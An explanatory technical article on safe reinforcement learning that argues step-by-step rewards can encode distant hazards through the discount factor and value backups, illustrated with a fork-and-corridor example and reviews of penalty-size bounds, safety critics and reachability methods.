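# Feedback granularity and planning horizon in safety learning: can step-by-step rewards encode distant hazards?

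## What is the claim that step-by-step rewards cannot warn of distant hazards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use it to train robots and language models. They also use it for safety, by giving harmful behaviour low scores so that the program learns to avoid it.

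Feedback granularity and planning horizon are easy to confuse, but a designer can change either without changing the other. Feedback granularity is the unit that receives a single score: a step, a segment of several steps, or a whole run. The planning horizon is how many future steps count in the objective the learner optimises. Some advocates of scoring whole runs treat the two as a single choice. They correctly observe that many harms build up over a sequence of actions, but infer from this that a score for each step can only teach a program to avoid immediate danger.

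### The basic terms

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the usual terms. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in a run.

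One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and it needs rescuing. A search that starts on a high charge never leads directly to the −3, but it can leave the robot on a low charge, and the next search might then drain the battery.

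A state has the Markov property if, once you know the state and the action taken, the earlier history doesn't help you predict what comes next. A photograph of a ball in flight lacks this property because it leaves out the ball's speed and direction. The ball's position and velocity together come much closer. Sutton and Barto describe the property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", so a designer can often obtain it by describing the situation more fully.

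The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step from now counts for about 39% of its full value. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the textbook calls the agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent gives distant rewards nearly full weight. A technical reason for keeping γ below 1 is that the sum then stays finite even if the run never ends (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

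A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. A second version gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. Reward and value often differ. The robot that searches on a low battery may well pick up a can and earn a good reward, but the value of searching is poor because the robot might then need rescuing.

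Safety researchers often measure harm separately from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total cost under a limit. Costs accumulate over future steps as rewards do, so they have their own value functions.

### A fork with a delayed loss

An agent chooses between two branches. The first gives an immediate reward of +1 and leads into a corridor of n steps, with only one available action at each step. Every step in the corridor gives a reward of 0 except the last, which gives -100. The second branch gives a reward of 0 and ends the run.

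The state records which branch the agent took and how far along it is, so it is Markov. Once the agent enters the corridor, it is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that no failure has happened yet but every course of action leads to one. The agent's only real decision is at the fork, and the only penalty comes n steps after the +1.

Someone labeling the corridor run step by step writes +1, then zeros, then −100, while someone labeling the whole run gives it one label, "unsafe".

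### The claim, and who makes it

The strongest form of the claim is that a reward for a single step carries information about that step only. On this view, an agent that learns from such rewards will take the +1 whenever the loss comes at a later step, however large the loss is, and only a label on the whole run can teach it to turn the other way.

The claim that step-by-step rewards cannot warn of distant hazards is an inference readers can draw from looser statements. No published paper appears to make it this flatly. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024) come closest in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, where they study agents that learn from a fixed collection of past runs, without new trial and error. They write that most existing methods rely on "local cost constraints at each time step", and that this "can lead to loss of sequential information" about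 the limit on the whole trajectory.

The paper's own definitions count against the claim, although that statement sounds very much like it out of context. Its cost value function adds up the discounted costs of all future steps, and the formal problem it starts from limits that sum, so a cost at step 50 already counts against a decision at step 1. The trajectory labels are even stronger evidence. Gong and colleagues judge whether each recorded run is safe by adding up its step costs and comparing the total with a threshold, so the verdict cannot contain any information that the step costs lacked. Runs over the threshold go into an "undesirable" set, together with the safe runs that earned the least reward, and the policy learns to produce runs unlike those. The method beat earlier ones on both reward and safety in a benchmark of 38 control tasks, but Gong and colleagues argue for it largely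 on the grounds that it avoids unstable competition between reward and cost during training, which is an argument about how to optimise.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, go further and say that safety has to be a function of the entire trajectory "if the state specification in CMDP is incomplete" (CMDP is the constrained decision process described above). A paraphrase can easily drop this condition, which turns their statement into the claim that step-by-step rewards cannot warn of distant hazards.

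Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, contrast rules about a single state, such as "don't touch lava", with rules about a whole run, such as a ban on touching lava more than three times. They argue that single-state rules "fail to capture the dynamic relationships and temporal aspects" that matter for safety. They are right that such a rule cannot limit the number of touches unless the state includes the count. But a harm that concerns one state can still be many steps away. The loss at the end of the corridor concerns only one state, however large n is.

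Similar phrases appear in recent work on language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of these agents, calls safety "a trajectory-level property that must be continuously assessed". *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) calls "isolated-step judgments insufficient" because the signs of a harmful plan may be scattered across earlier requests and tool outputs. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that delayed and compositional risk signals "often escape local moderation". All three concern how much a judge has to read before it can recognise a risk. A judge that has read everything so far can still give a verdict after every step, and *PASTABench* marks the turn in each trajectory where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where carrying on would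 lead to irreversible harm.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) make almost the opposite complaint, that feedback is too coarse. They train agents on comparisons between complete trajectories, which capture "safety distinctions often missed by scalar rewards". By scalar reward they mean a single score at the end of a run, which may rate an agent that follows a malicious instruction and aborts late about as highly as one that refuses at once. A penalty on the step where the agent obeyed would also distinguish the two runs.

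Some of the confusion may come from how introductions describe reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a signal that "evaluates the immediate consequence of the action". It then stresses that the agent's objective is long-term return, but a reader who stops at the definition is already close to concluding that step-by-step rewards cannot warn of distant hazards.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that large negative rewards did not stop deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, from returning to catastrophic states. This older result looks like support for the claim, but the cause was forgetting. These networks train on a store of recent experience, and once the disasters drop out of the store, the value estimates stop discouraging a return. The penalties encoded the danger well enough while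 they were still in the training data.

### Four questions that the claim runs together

If a trajectory label is simply the total of the step rewards, the step labels contain more information, because adding them gives the total but the steps cannot be recovered from it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) treats the size of the labelled unit as a practical choice. An evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then marks contiguous segments of it as safe or unsafe. In simple environments, one label can cover the entire trajectory. Where trajectories are long and violations rare, the paper suggests shorter segments, which require more labelling but make it easier to work out which earlier steps caused a later result (credit assignment). Its advice for distant, infrequent hazards is therefore to label more finely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

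The planning horizon is separate from the granularity of feedback, and is set by the discount factor γ or by a hard cut-off after which rewards stop counting. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) gives the agent a safe-or-unsafe label for each state-action pair, which is about as fine as feedback gets, and distinguishes a "long-term" safety constraint from an "instantaneous" one. Both constraints use the same labels but cover different stretches of the future. *MONA* (2025), which aims to stop agents from gaming their rewards over many steps, describes the optimisation horizon as "a dial for tuning a safety-performance tradeoff".

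A step label can record what just happened or what the judge expects to follow. The +1 at the fork records that the agent turned and received a reward. A judge who knows where the corridor leads could instead give the turn itself a very low score. This is a forward-looking label, meaning a step label that includes the judge's estimate of what the action will lead to. An agent with γ = 0 that learns from such labels takes the safe branch, because the low score is attached to the step it is considering. The warning is only as good as the judge's forecast, but even a step label combined with the shortest possible horizon can warn of a distant hazard.

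Finally, the state description may or may not be Markov. Suppose both branches of the fork lead into rooms that look identical, and the agent's state records only that it is in the room. If the loss later strikes only those who came through one of the doors, no label on that state can be right for both groups. A verdict on the whole run can be right because the run includes the choice of door, and a step label can be right if the state records the door. Low and Kumar's condition describes this situation, which is the only one where the claim identifies a real limit on information. The limit doesn't depend on distance, since it would be the same if the loss came one step after the room.

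### Label unit against planning horizon

The unit of the label and the planning horizon combine in four ways.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | *MONA*: an overseer judges each step with its likely consequences in mind, and the agent optimises only the judgement on the present step | *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*: every state and action has a safe-or-unsafe label, and the constraint reaches over future steps |
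| Trajectory labels | A constructed case: a program fits a reward for each step to verdicts on whole runs, and the agent then takes whichever action has the highest fitted reward now | *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*: verdicts on segments or whole runs become costs for single states, and the agent limits its total cost over the run |

Accepting the claim amounts to assuming that only the top-left and bottom-right cells exist. But the top-right cell is ordinary reinforcement learning. People forget the bottom-left cell, which is easiest to see by taking apart a bottom-right system.

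*OSIL* (2026), for example, starts from whole trajectories marked as non-preferred and fits a cost model that estimates how likely each state-action pair is to be non-preferred. It then uses this model to learn a cost value function, which gives the expected long-term cost of an action. The trajectory labels are used to fit the cost model, while the foresight comes from the value function. Without the value function, if the agent just chose the action with the lowest fitted cost at each moment, the labels would be equally coarse but the agent would look only one step ahead.

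Such an agent makes the same mistake at the fork. Suppose the fitted rewards match the true ones, with the −100 at the end of the corridor. The greedy agent compares the immediate rewards, +1 and 0, and takes the +1. Although it was trained on judgments of entire runs, it is as short-sighted as an agent that never saw a trajectory label.

The result depends on where the fit places the penalty. Every run that takes the bad branch from the fork passes through every step of the corridor, so a penalty on the turn explains the verdict "unsafe" as well as a penalty at the end. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards, the optimiser can distribute them over the steps in whatever way best fits the data. If the fit happened to put the whole penalty on the turn, even the greedy agent would be safe. Some further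 data, such as runs that begin at the last step of the corridor and are still judged unsafe, would move the penalty to the end and make the greedy agent unsafe again.

A more systematic exception arises in systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of trajectory segments, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Designers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the larger total reward. If people instead prefer the segment whose actions come closer to the best available ones, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best choice in that state, counting all later consequences. An agent that greedily maximises a good estimate of the advantage is not short-sighted, because the estimate already includes those consequences.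 The bottom-left cell therefore contains short-sighted agents only where the fitted function is actually a reward.

A system's cell also depends on what counts as a step. A step can be any successive stage of decision-making, not only a fixed interval of time. Language model training often treats a complete response as one action with one reward, which the survey calls the bandit view. On that view, the label is a step label and the horizon is a single step. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step instead, the same label is a trajectory label and the same training is optimisation over the whole run.

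Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, caution against applying methods from the one-decision setting to robot control, where errors in the learned rewards and costs accumulate over many dependent decisions. They skip the cost model and train the policy directly on safe-or-unsafe verdicts about segments. They worry that estimated step costs may be inaccurate. This is a serious objection to some step costs, but it doesn't show that an accurate step cost cannot influence decisions made long before it.

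For each case, we can therefore ask whether the trajectory signal carries information that step labels on a Markov state lack, or only changes how hard the same information is to use. At the fork as first described, the verdict "unsafe" follows from the −100 and adds no information. It does add information when the two rooms are identical and the state no longer records which door the agent took. Even when the signal only changes how hard the information is to use, that can still matter a good deal in practice. For example, the deep Q-networks of 2016 received the penalties they needed but still returned to the catastrophic states.

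## How does a penalty at one step reach decisions made long before it?

A penalty affects earlier decisions through the value function, because the value of each state includes the discounted value of the state that follows. At the fork, the agent can therefore learn to avoid the turn even though the −100 comes only at the last step of the corridor and nobody labels the turn itself as dangerous. How far back the penalty still changes a decision depends on its size, the discount factor γ and the rewards the agent can collect before it.

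### Backing the penalty up through the fork

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of an action through the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In a random environment, the second term is an average over the possible next states. Computing the left side from the right side is called a backup.

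In a corridor of three steps with γ = 0.9, suppose the last step is worth −100. The step before it has a reward of 0, so it is worth 0.9 × −100 = −90, and the first step is worth 0.9 × −90 = −81. At the fork, the risky branch is worth 1 + 0.9 × −81 = −71.9. The safe branch is worth 0, so the agent takes it, although the only label it received for the risky turn was +1.

Each backup multiplies the penalty by γ. With n steps in the corridor, the risky branch is therefore worth 1 − 100γⁿ:

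| Corridor length | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | +1 | −33.9 | −89.4 | −99 |
| n = 50 | +1 | +0.485 | −59.5 | −99 |
| n = 500 | +1 | +1.00 | +0.34 | −99 |

Every cell in a row uses the same step rewards. At n = 50, an agent with γ = 0.99 avoids the risky branch, while an agent with γ = 0.9 takes it. The break-even distance, where 100γⁿ = 1, is about 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 458 steps for γ = 0.99.

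Beyond that distance, the agent still counts the penalty, but the +1 outweighs it. With γ = 0.9 and n = 50, the penalty lowers the agent's estimate by about half a point. The agent is following its objective, so a designer who dislikes the result has to change γ or the size of the penalty.

An agent without a map of the corridor has to learn these values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With the simplest version of this rule, it can take many runs before the −100 penalty affects the estimate at the fork. The rule also assumes that the state is Markov, because it assigns the same value to any two histories that end in the same state.

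### Why a label on the whole run can look more far-sighted

Suppose a labeller watches a run through the corridor, adds the +1 to the −100 and gives the agent the total, −99, at the end, with zeros everywhere else. The risky branch is now worth −99γⁿ, which is negative for every γ above 0. With γ = 0.9 and n = 50 it is worth −0.51, so the agent takes the safe branch, whereas the same agent took the risky branch when it learned from step rewards.

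The labeller computed the total from the step labels, so the total adds no information and only changes when the +1 arrives. With step rewards, the agent counts the +1 at full weight and multiplies the −100 by γⁿ. When the total comes at the end, both are multiplied by the same factor, so the agent's choice depends on the sign of the total. Lumping the rewards together changed the agent's objective by removing the discount between the early gain and the late loss.

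A designer can get the same result from step rewards by setting γ = 1, which makes the risky branch worth −99 at any distance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that has to follow norms, with one value function for reward and another for expected violations. The agent uses reward only to choose among the actions with the fewest expected violations. For tasks that are sure to end, the paper recommends γ = 1 for the violation function, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight. At the fork, such an agent would compare one violation with none, so the +1 would not affect its choice.

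Replacing step-by-step rewards with a single total at the end of the run doesn't always make an agent safer. For example, an action might do damage worth −100 immediately and then earn +1 on each of the next 150 steps. With γ = 0.99, step-by-step rewards give the action a value of about −23, so the agent refuses it. If the agent instead receives the undiscounted total of +50 at the end, the action's value is about +11 and the agent accepts it.

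A lumped penalty also fades with distance. In the example above, this fading never changed the agent's choice, but only because the safe branch was worth exactly 0. If the agent immediately loses 1 point by taking the safe branch, an agent with γ = 0.9 that learns from totals will enter the corridor once n reaches 44.

### How large the penalty has to be

If γ is fixed, the designer can still raise the penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty is enough. The designer lists the states that count as violations, such as a robot having fallen over, but doesn't have to say which states are irrecoverable, which would require knowing how the system behaves.

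Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too close and too fast, it will hit the pedestrian even if the driver brakes now. The time it takes to stop limits how far ahead the driver needs to look. They generalise this by assuming that there is a horizon H\* such that any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H\* steps, whatever the agent does.

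In this set-up, an agent that reaches a violation stays there forever and receives a penalty of C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The derivation compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one.

After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max on each of H\* steps before it starts paying C. Its return is therefore at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H\*) − Cγ^H\*] / (1 − γ).

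After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and even if it earns only r_min on every step, its return is r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives

r_max − γ^H\*(r_max + C) < r_min,

and rearranging gives the condition

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max.

The table below gives the required penalties for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Its last column converts the endlessly repeated penalty C into a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) on reaching the violation, which is easier to compare with the −100 at the fork.

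| Horizon H\* | C, paid at every step after failure | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

A small penalty is enough when disaster follows soon after the point of no return. When disaster comes 1,000 steps later, the required penalty is still finite, but it is millions of times larger than any ordinary reward, and it would be hard for a neural network to estimate both accurately.

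The condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary, because it assumes that the agent earns the maximum reward at every step until failure. At the fork, the agent earns +1 once and then nothing. With γ = 0.9 and n = 50, a single penalty of just over 194 would make it turn away, while the general condition requires about 1,930.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah, its head touching the ground. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements and uses it to generate imagined runs of 10 steps. It then trains a value function with γ = 0.99 on real and imagined experience, and sets C from the condition and the rewards seen so far. The standard versions of three of these tasks include a bonus for staying upright, which the researchers removed so that the reward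 itself would not encode safety.

They trained each method five times. Their curves show their method reaching returns similar to or better than those of four earlier methods that learn without a model, "with a fraction of the violations". When they set C by hand, larger values produced fewer violations but slower progress on the task. Imagined runs of 10 steps worked slightly better than runs of 5.

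The planning horizons also differed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The four earlier methods estimate danger separately, with its own discount factor. Tuning tried factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and selected 0.5 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the other robots. With a factor of 0.6, a certain fall ten steps away gets a danger score of only 0.006. For the humanoid, the threshold for acting on the score was 0.4, so a certain fall crossed it one step ahead (0.6) but not two steps ahead (0.36). Some of the advantage may therefore come from looking further ahead and not from the model. But tuning may have favored short horizons because longer ones were harder to learn from real experience alone.

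Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, reuse the same condition with H\* = 10. They add a warning at earlier steps by reducing any positive reward for an action as its estimated danger rises. An action with a harmless immediate result can lose reward because of what the estimate predicts will follow, so the program in effect generates its own forward-looking labels.

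They compared the method with six others, including one that used the penalty alone, on seven simulated robot tasks. Their method had the highest returns and the fewest failures in two tasks. In three more it had fewer failures with comparable returns, and in the remaining two it had higher returns with nearly the best safety record. The penalty alone already affected earlier decisions, so the extra signal seems to have made the same information easier to learn from.

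### The viability kernel

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result in more general terms. They start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure or irrecoverable, meaning that the system will fail in finite time whatever it does. In the fork, the junction is inside the kernel and the whole corridor is outside.

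A single, large enough penalty p on failure can make every optimal policy both safe and as good as the best policy that never fails. The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel, the set of states from which failure can be avoided. Inside the kernel, an agent can follow a safe policy and never incur the penalty, so raising p cannot push the optimal value below what the best safe policy earns. Outside it, every policy fails within some maximum time T_f and loses at least pγ^T_f, so raising p lowers every value without limit. At some finite p, leaving the kernel becomes worse than staying in it from every state where the agent can do either. Any larger penalty also works, and none of them changes which safe policy is best.

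The required penalty grows in proportion to 1/γ^T_f, as in Thomas and colleagues' condition, but it also depends on where the ordinary rewards are. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite. Its state is its distance from the planet and its speed towards or away from it, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They use γ = 0.6, so a penalty nine steps away is discounted to about 1% of its size.

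If the satellite receives a reward only for sitting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough, because it can reach the target from every state in the kernel and can't collect that reward on the way to failure. A second reward gave the satellite 1 whenever it was near the right distance, regardless of speed. The satellite could then collect rewards while moving too fast to be saved, and making the value function safe took a penalty of 111. A third reward, which penalised high speed and use of the thruster, needed a penalty of 136, because the satellite could lose points by staying safe that it would avoid losing by failing.

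A longer planning horizon usually lowers the required penalty, but there are exceptions. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses points until it reaches the far end, while a robot that drives off the edge gains points until it hits the floor. Suppose the fall takes 1 unit of time and crossing the shelf takes 5. If discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.1 units, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4,400. If the same reduction takes 1 unit, the minimum is 4.4. With almost no discounting, the minimum rises towards 6, because the robot now counts all the points it would lose while crossing.

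They conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, penalising the earlier one is better. At the fork, this would mean moving the penalty from the end of the corridor to its entrance. That would make the decision less sensitive to γ, but the designer must know that the corridor is a trap.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with random disturbances if some policy can withstand all of them, but they don't prove this. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the value function. A network that lowers its estimate for a doomed state may also lower its estimates for safe states nearby, and the proof depends on keeping the two sets of estimates separate.

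Many training algorithms, including the one that both Thomas and colleagues and Honari and colleagues built on, give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this bonus no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe, because every action keeps some probability. A large enough penalty can still make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action in each state matches that of the best strictly safe policy. An agent that explores at random during training and always takes its most likely action afterwards could therefore be safe in use, though again the proof covers only deterministic systems.

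### When some risk is unavoidable

In a random environment, there may be no policy that avoids failure with certainty, so the viability kernel can be empty. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to this case. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of failure is at least p even with the best later behaviour, and they assume that irrecoverable actions lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their inequality has a usable solution only if qγ^H is greater than p. However, they also state that q cannot exceed p, which would mean that no penalty satisfies the inequality. The sketch could still work if there is a clear gap between nearly safe actions and nearly hopeless ones, because q could then be larger than p.

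*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) redefines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which still makes sense when that probability can't be zero. It covers tasks without discounting in which every run ends at a goal or in an unsafe state.

One of their examples is a chain of four states in which the agent loses 1 point per move. The unsafe state is one move from the start and the goal is two moves away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no more than 1 point, the best policy is to go straight there, because this ends the run sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 points before the agent prefers the goal. With a smaller penalty, the agent chooses the unsafe state even though it takes into account every reward up to the end of the run.

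Their proposed reward for entering an unsafe state, the Minmax penalty, is

min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D / K}.

D is the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish a run. K is its controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely (the paper writes it as C). For example, with rewards between −0.1 and +1, a diameter of 20 and full control (K = 1), the Minmax penalty is −22. If K falls to 0.5, the penalty doubles to −44. When the outcome depends more on chance, a careful policy raises the chance of ending safely by less, so the penalty has to be larger to make that policy worth the reward it gives up.

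Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this level makes the optimal policy safe by their definition. Their further claim, that any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are, is too strong. If the safe route also yields the most task reward, an optimal agent will take it with little or no penalty.

The agent usually doesn't know D or K, so it estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. In a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and the agent learned a larger penalty when random actions were more frequent. In a harder navigation task, where any collision ended the run, the method had far fewer failures but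 lower returns than three standard algorithms, two of them designed to limit costs.

A penalty is less suitable when the designer wants to allow a specific amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which earns a reward and then causes failure. Under their risk limit, the best policy takes this risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal agent always takes it, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so the 10% mixture the designer wanted is no better than any other.

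*The Oversight Game* (2025), which models a person overseeing an AI agent, shows that the penalty must be larger when unsafe policies can have a lower probability of violation. Its guarantee requires every unsafe policy to have at least a minimum probability of violation, called the margin η. The penalty must exceed the greatest possible cost of oversight per step divided by (1 − γ)η. If that cost is 1, γ is 0.99 and η is 1%, the penalty must exceed 10,000. Without this margin, any penalty could fail to deter a policy whose risk is small enough.

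### Value functions for safety alone

A safety critic is a separate value function that predicts failure. Honari and colleagues label each state 1 if it is a violation and 0 otherwise, and give the critic its own discount factor, γ_safe. If failure is certain in k steps, the critic's value is γ_safe^k.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the discount factor γ_safe, used by a critic that predicts safety, as the probability that the run continues after each step. The critic's value is then the probability that the agent stays safe until the run stops. With γ_safe = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps, so hazards much further away have little effect on the value.

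*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a critic to penalise states that are still safe but lead towards a violation, so the agent receives a penalty before any cost occurs. The paper notes that a low danger value from this critic may mean that a violation is unlikely or that it is far off. With a discount factor of γ_safe = 0.99, a value of about 0.5 could mean an even chance of failure right now or certain failure in 69 steps.

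Reachability methods, which come from control theory, replace the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, write the rule as

V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)},

where x is the current state, x′ is the next state under the robot's policy, and ℓ is a safety signal that is positive during a violation. V is therefore the worst signal that will ever occur. At the fork, let ℓ be +1 at the loss and −1 everywhere else. The backup then gives every step of the corridor a value of +1, however long it is, and no early gain can offset this, because rewards don't appear in the rule. The labels are still step labels.

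The undiscounted rule is hard to learn from directly, because repeated backups need not settle on a single answer. The usual remedy is to add a discount:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}.

Discounting brings the distance problem back. In the corridor, the value k steps before the loss becomes 2γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.99, it is positive up to 68 steps before the loss and negative at 69, so anyone who treats negative values as safe would wrongly judge the entrance to a 100-step corridor safe. With γ = 0.9, the value is positive only up to 6 steps before the loss. Researchers therefore often raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen and colleagues instead use a different update that stays stable without this discount, and they report more accurate safety boundaries on simulated and real humanoid robots.

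*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a discounted value function that crosses zero in the same places as the undiscounted one, so discounting changes the size of the values but not the boundary they define. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) instead limits the time span, which makes discounting optional.

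*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value as β^N, where β is the discount factor, if the agent reaches a safe set of states after N steps without failing first, and as 0 otherwise. In a deterministic system, a positive value therefore means that the agent reaches the safe set without failing, however many steps it takes. But with β = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the value is about 0.00004, and error in a learned estimate could easily make it indistinguishable from zero.

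A designer can also give earlier states the final label directly. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) compares this method with passing the label back through the Bellman equation. In both cases, the label is a safety score for a language model's finished text. The direct method trains the value of every intermediate state to match that score.

### Estimation errors and hazards that never occur in training

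*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to estimate these safety values for complex systems without knowing their equations. The learner needs only a simulator or a physical system that returns the next state. However, the values it learns are estimates of the exact values used in the proofs.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) shows how to allow for bounded errors in its critic, which gives positive values to unsafe states. If the estimates are never wrong by more than ε, accepting only states with estimates at or below −ε excludes every unsafe state. The paper's experiments accept estimates up to 0, so unsafe states whose true value is between 0 and ε can be accepted. In the discounted corridor above, with γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too optimistic by 0.1 shortens the warning from 68 steps to 59. Distant hazards are the easiest to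 miss because discounting has already moved their values closer to the threshold.

A backup can't propagate a penalty that the learner has never received. If a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 trajectories, the learner needs about 30,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One sighting is rarely enough to show which decisions caused it. Labelling whole trajectories doesn't help, because every trajectory without the hazard is correctly labelled "safe". A forward-looking label could help if the judge knows about the hazard from another source.

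Even a hazard that the agent has estimated perfectly may not change its behaviour. If the corridor ended in the −100 only once in 10,000 runs, the expected loss would be 0.01, and the agent would take the +1 at any γ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that safety is "not merely another reward term", partly because violations can be rare but catastrophic and may be unacceptable even during training. This objection also applies to trajectory rewards, because averaging over whole runs dilutes a rare disaster just as much.

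Failures are scarce, so researchers often create some. Chen and colleagues push their simulated robot towards unsafe positions at the start of each episode. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) fits safety values to a large set of extreme driving data. Honari and colleagues store unsafe transitions in a separate memory and keep training the safety critic on them, which should also reduce the forgetting that made the 2016 deep Q-networks return to catastrophic states.

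In the model-based approach of Thomas and colleagues, the engineer has already specified which states are violations, so the agent can also reach one in an imagined run and learn from the penalty before it happens in reality. This works only if the learned model is accurate near the hazard, where the agent may have little experience. Errors also build up as imagined runs get longer, which is one reason the researchers kept theirs to 10 steps.

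## What happens when labels stay per-step and only the horizon changes?

At the fork, an agent with the same step rewards takes or refuses the risky branch depending only on γ. Researchers have run similar comparisons with real learners, using ratings from people and from programs. In most of them, a longer horizon changed behaviour substantially, so step labels do not confine a learner to the next step. The change was often for the worse, either because the labels represented something other than what the learning algorithm assumed or because they omitted something the learner could exploit.

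### Rating one action at a time

In TAMER, a person watches an agent act and rates its actions by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. People react late, so the program spreads each key press over the actions just before it. It then fits a model that predicts the rating of any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent never adds up future ratings, so its discount factor γ is 0.

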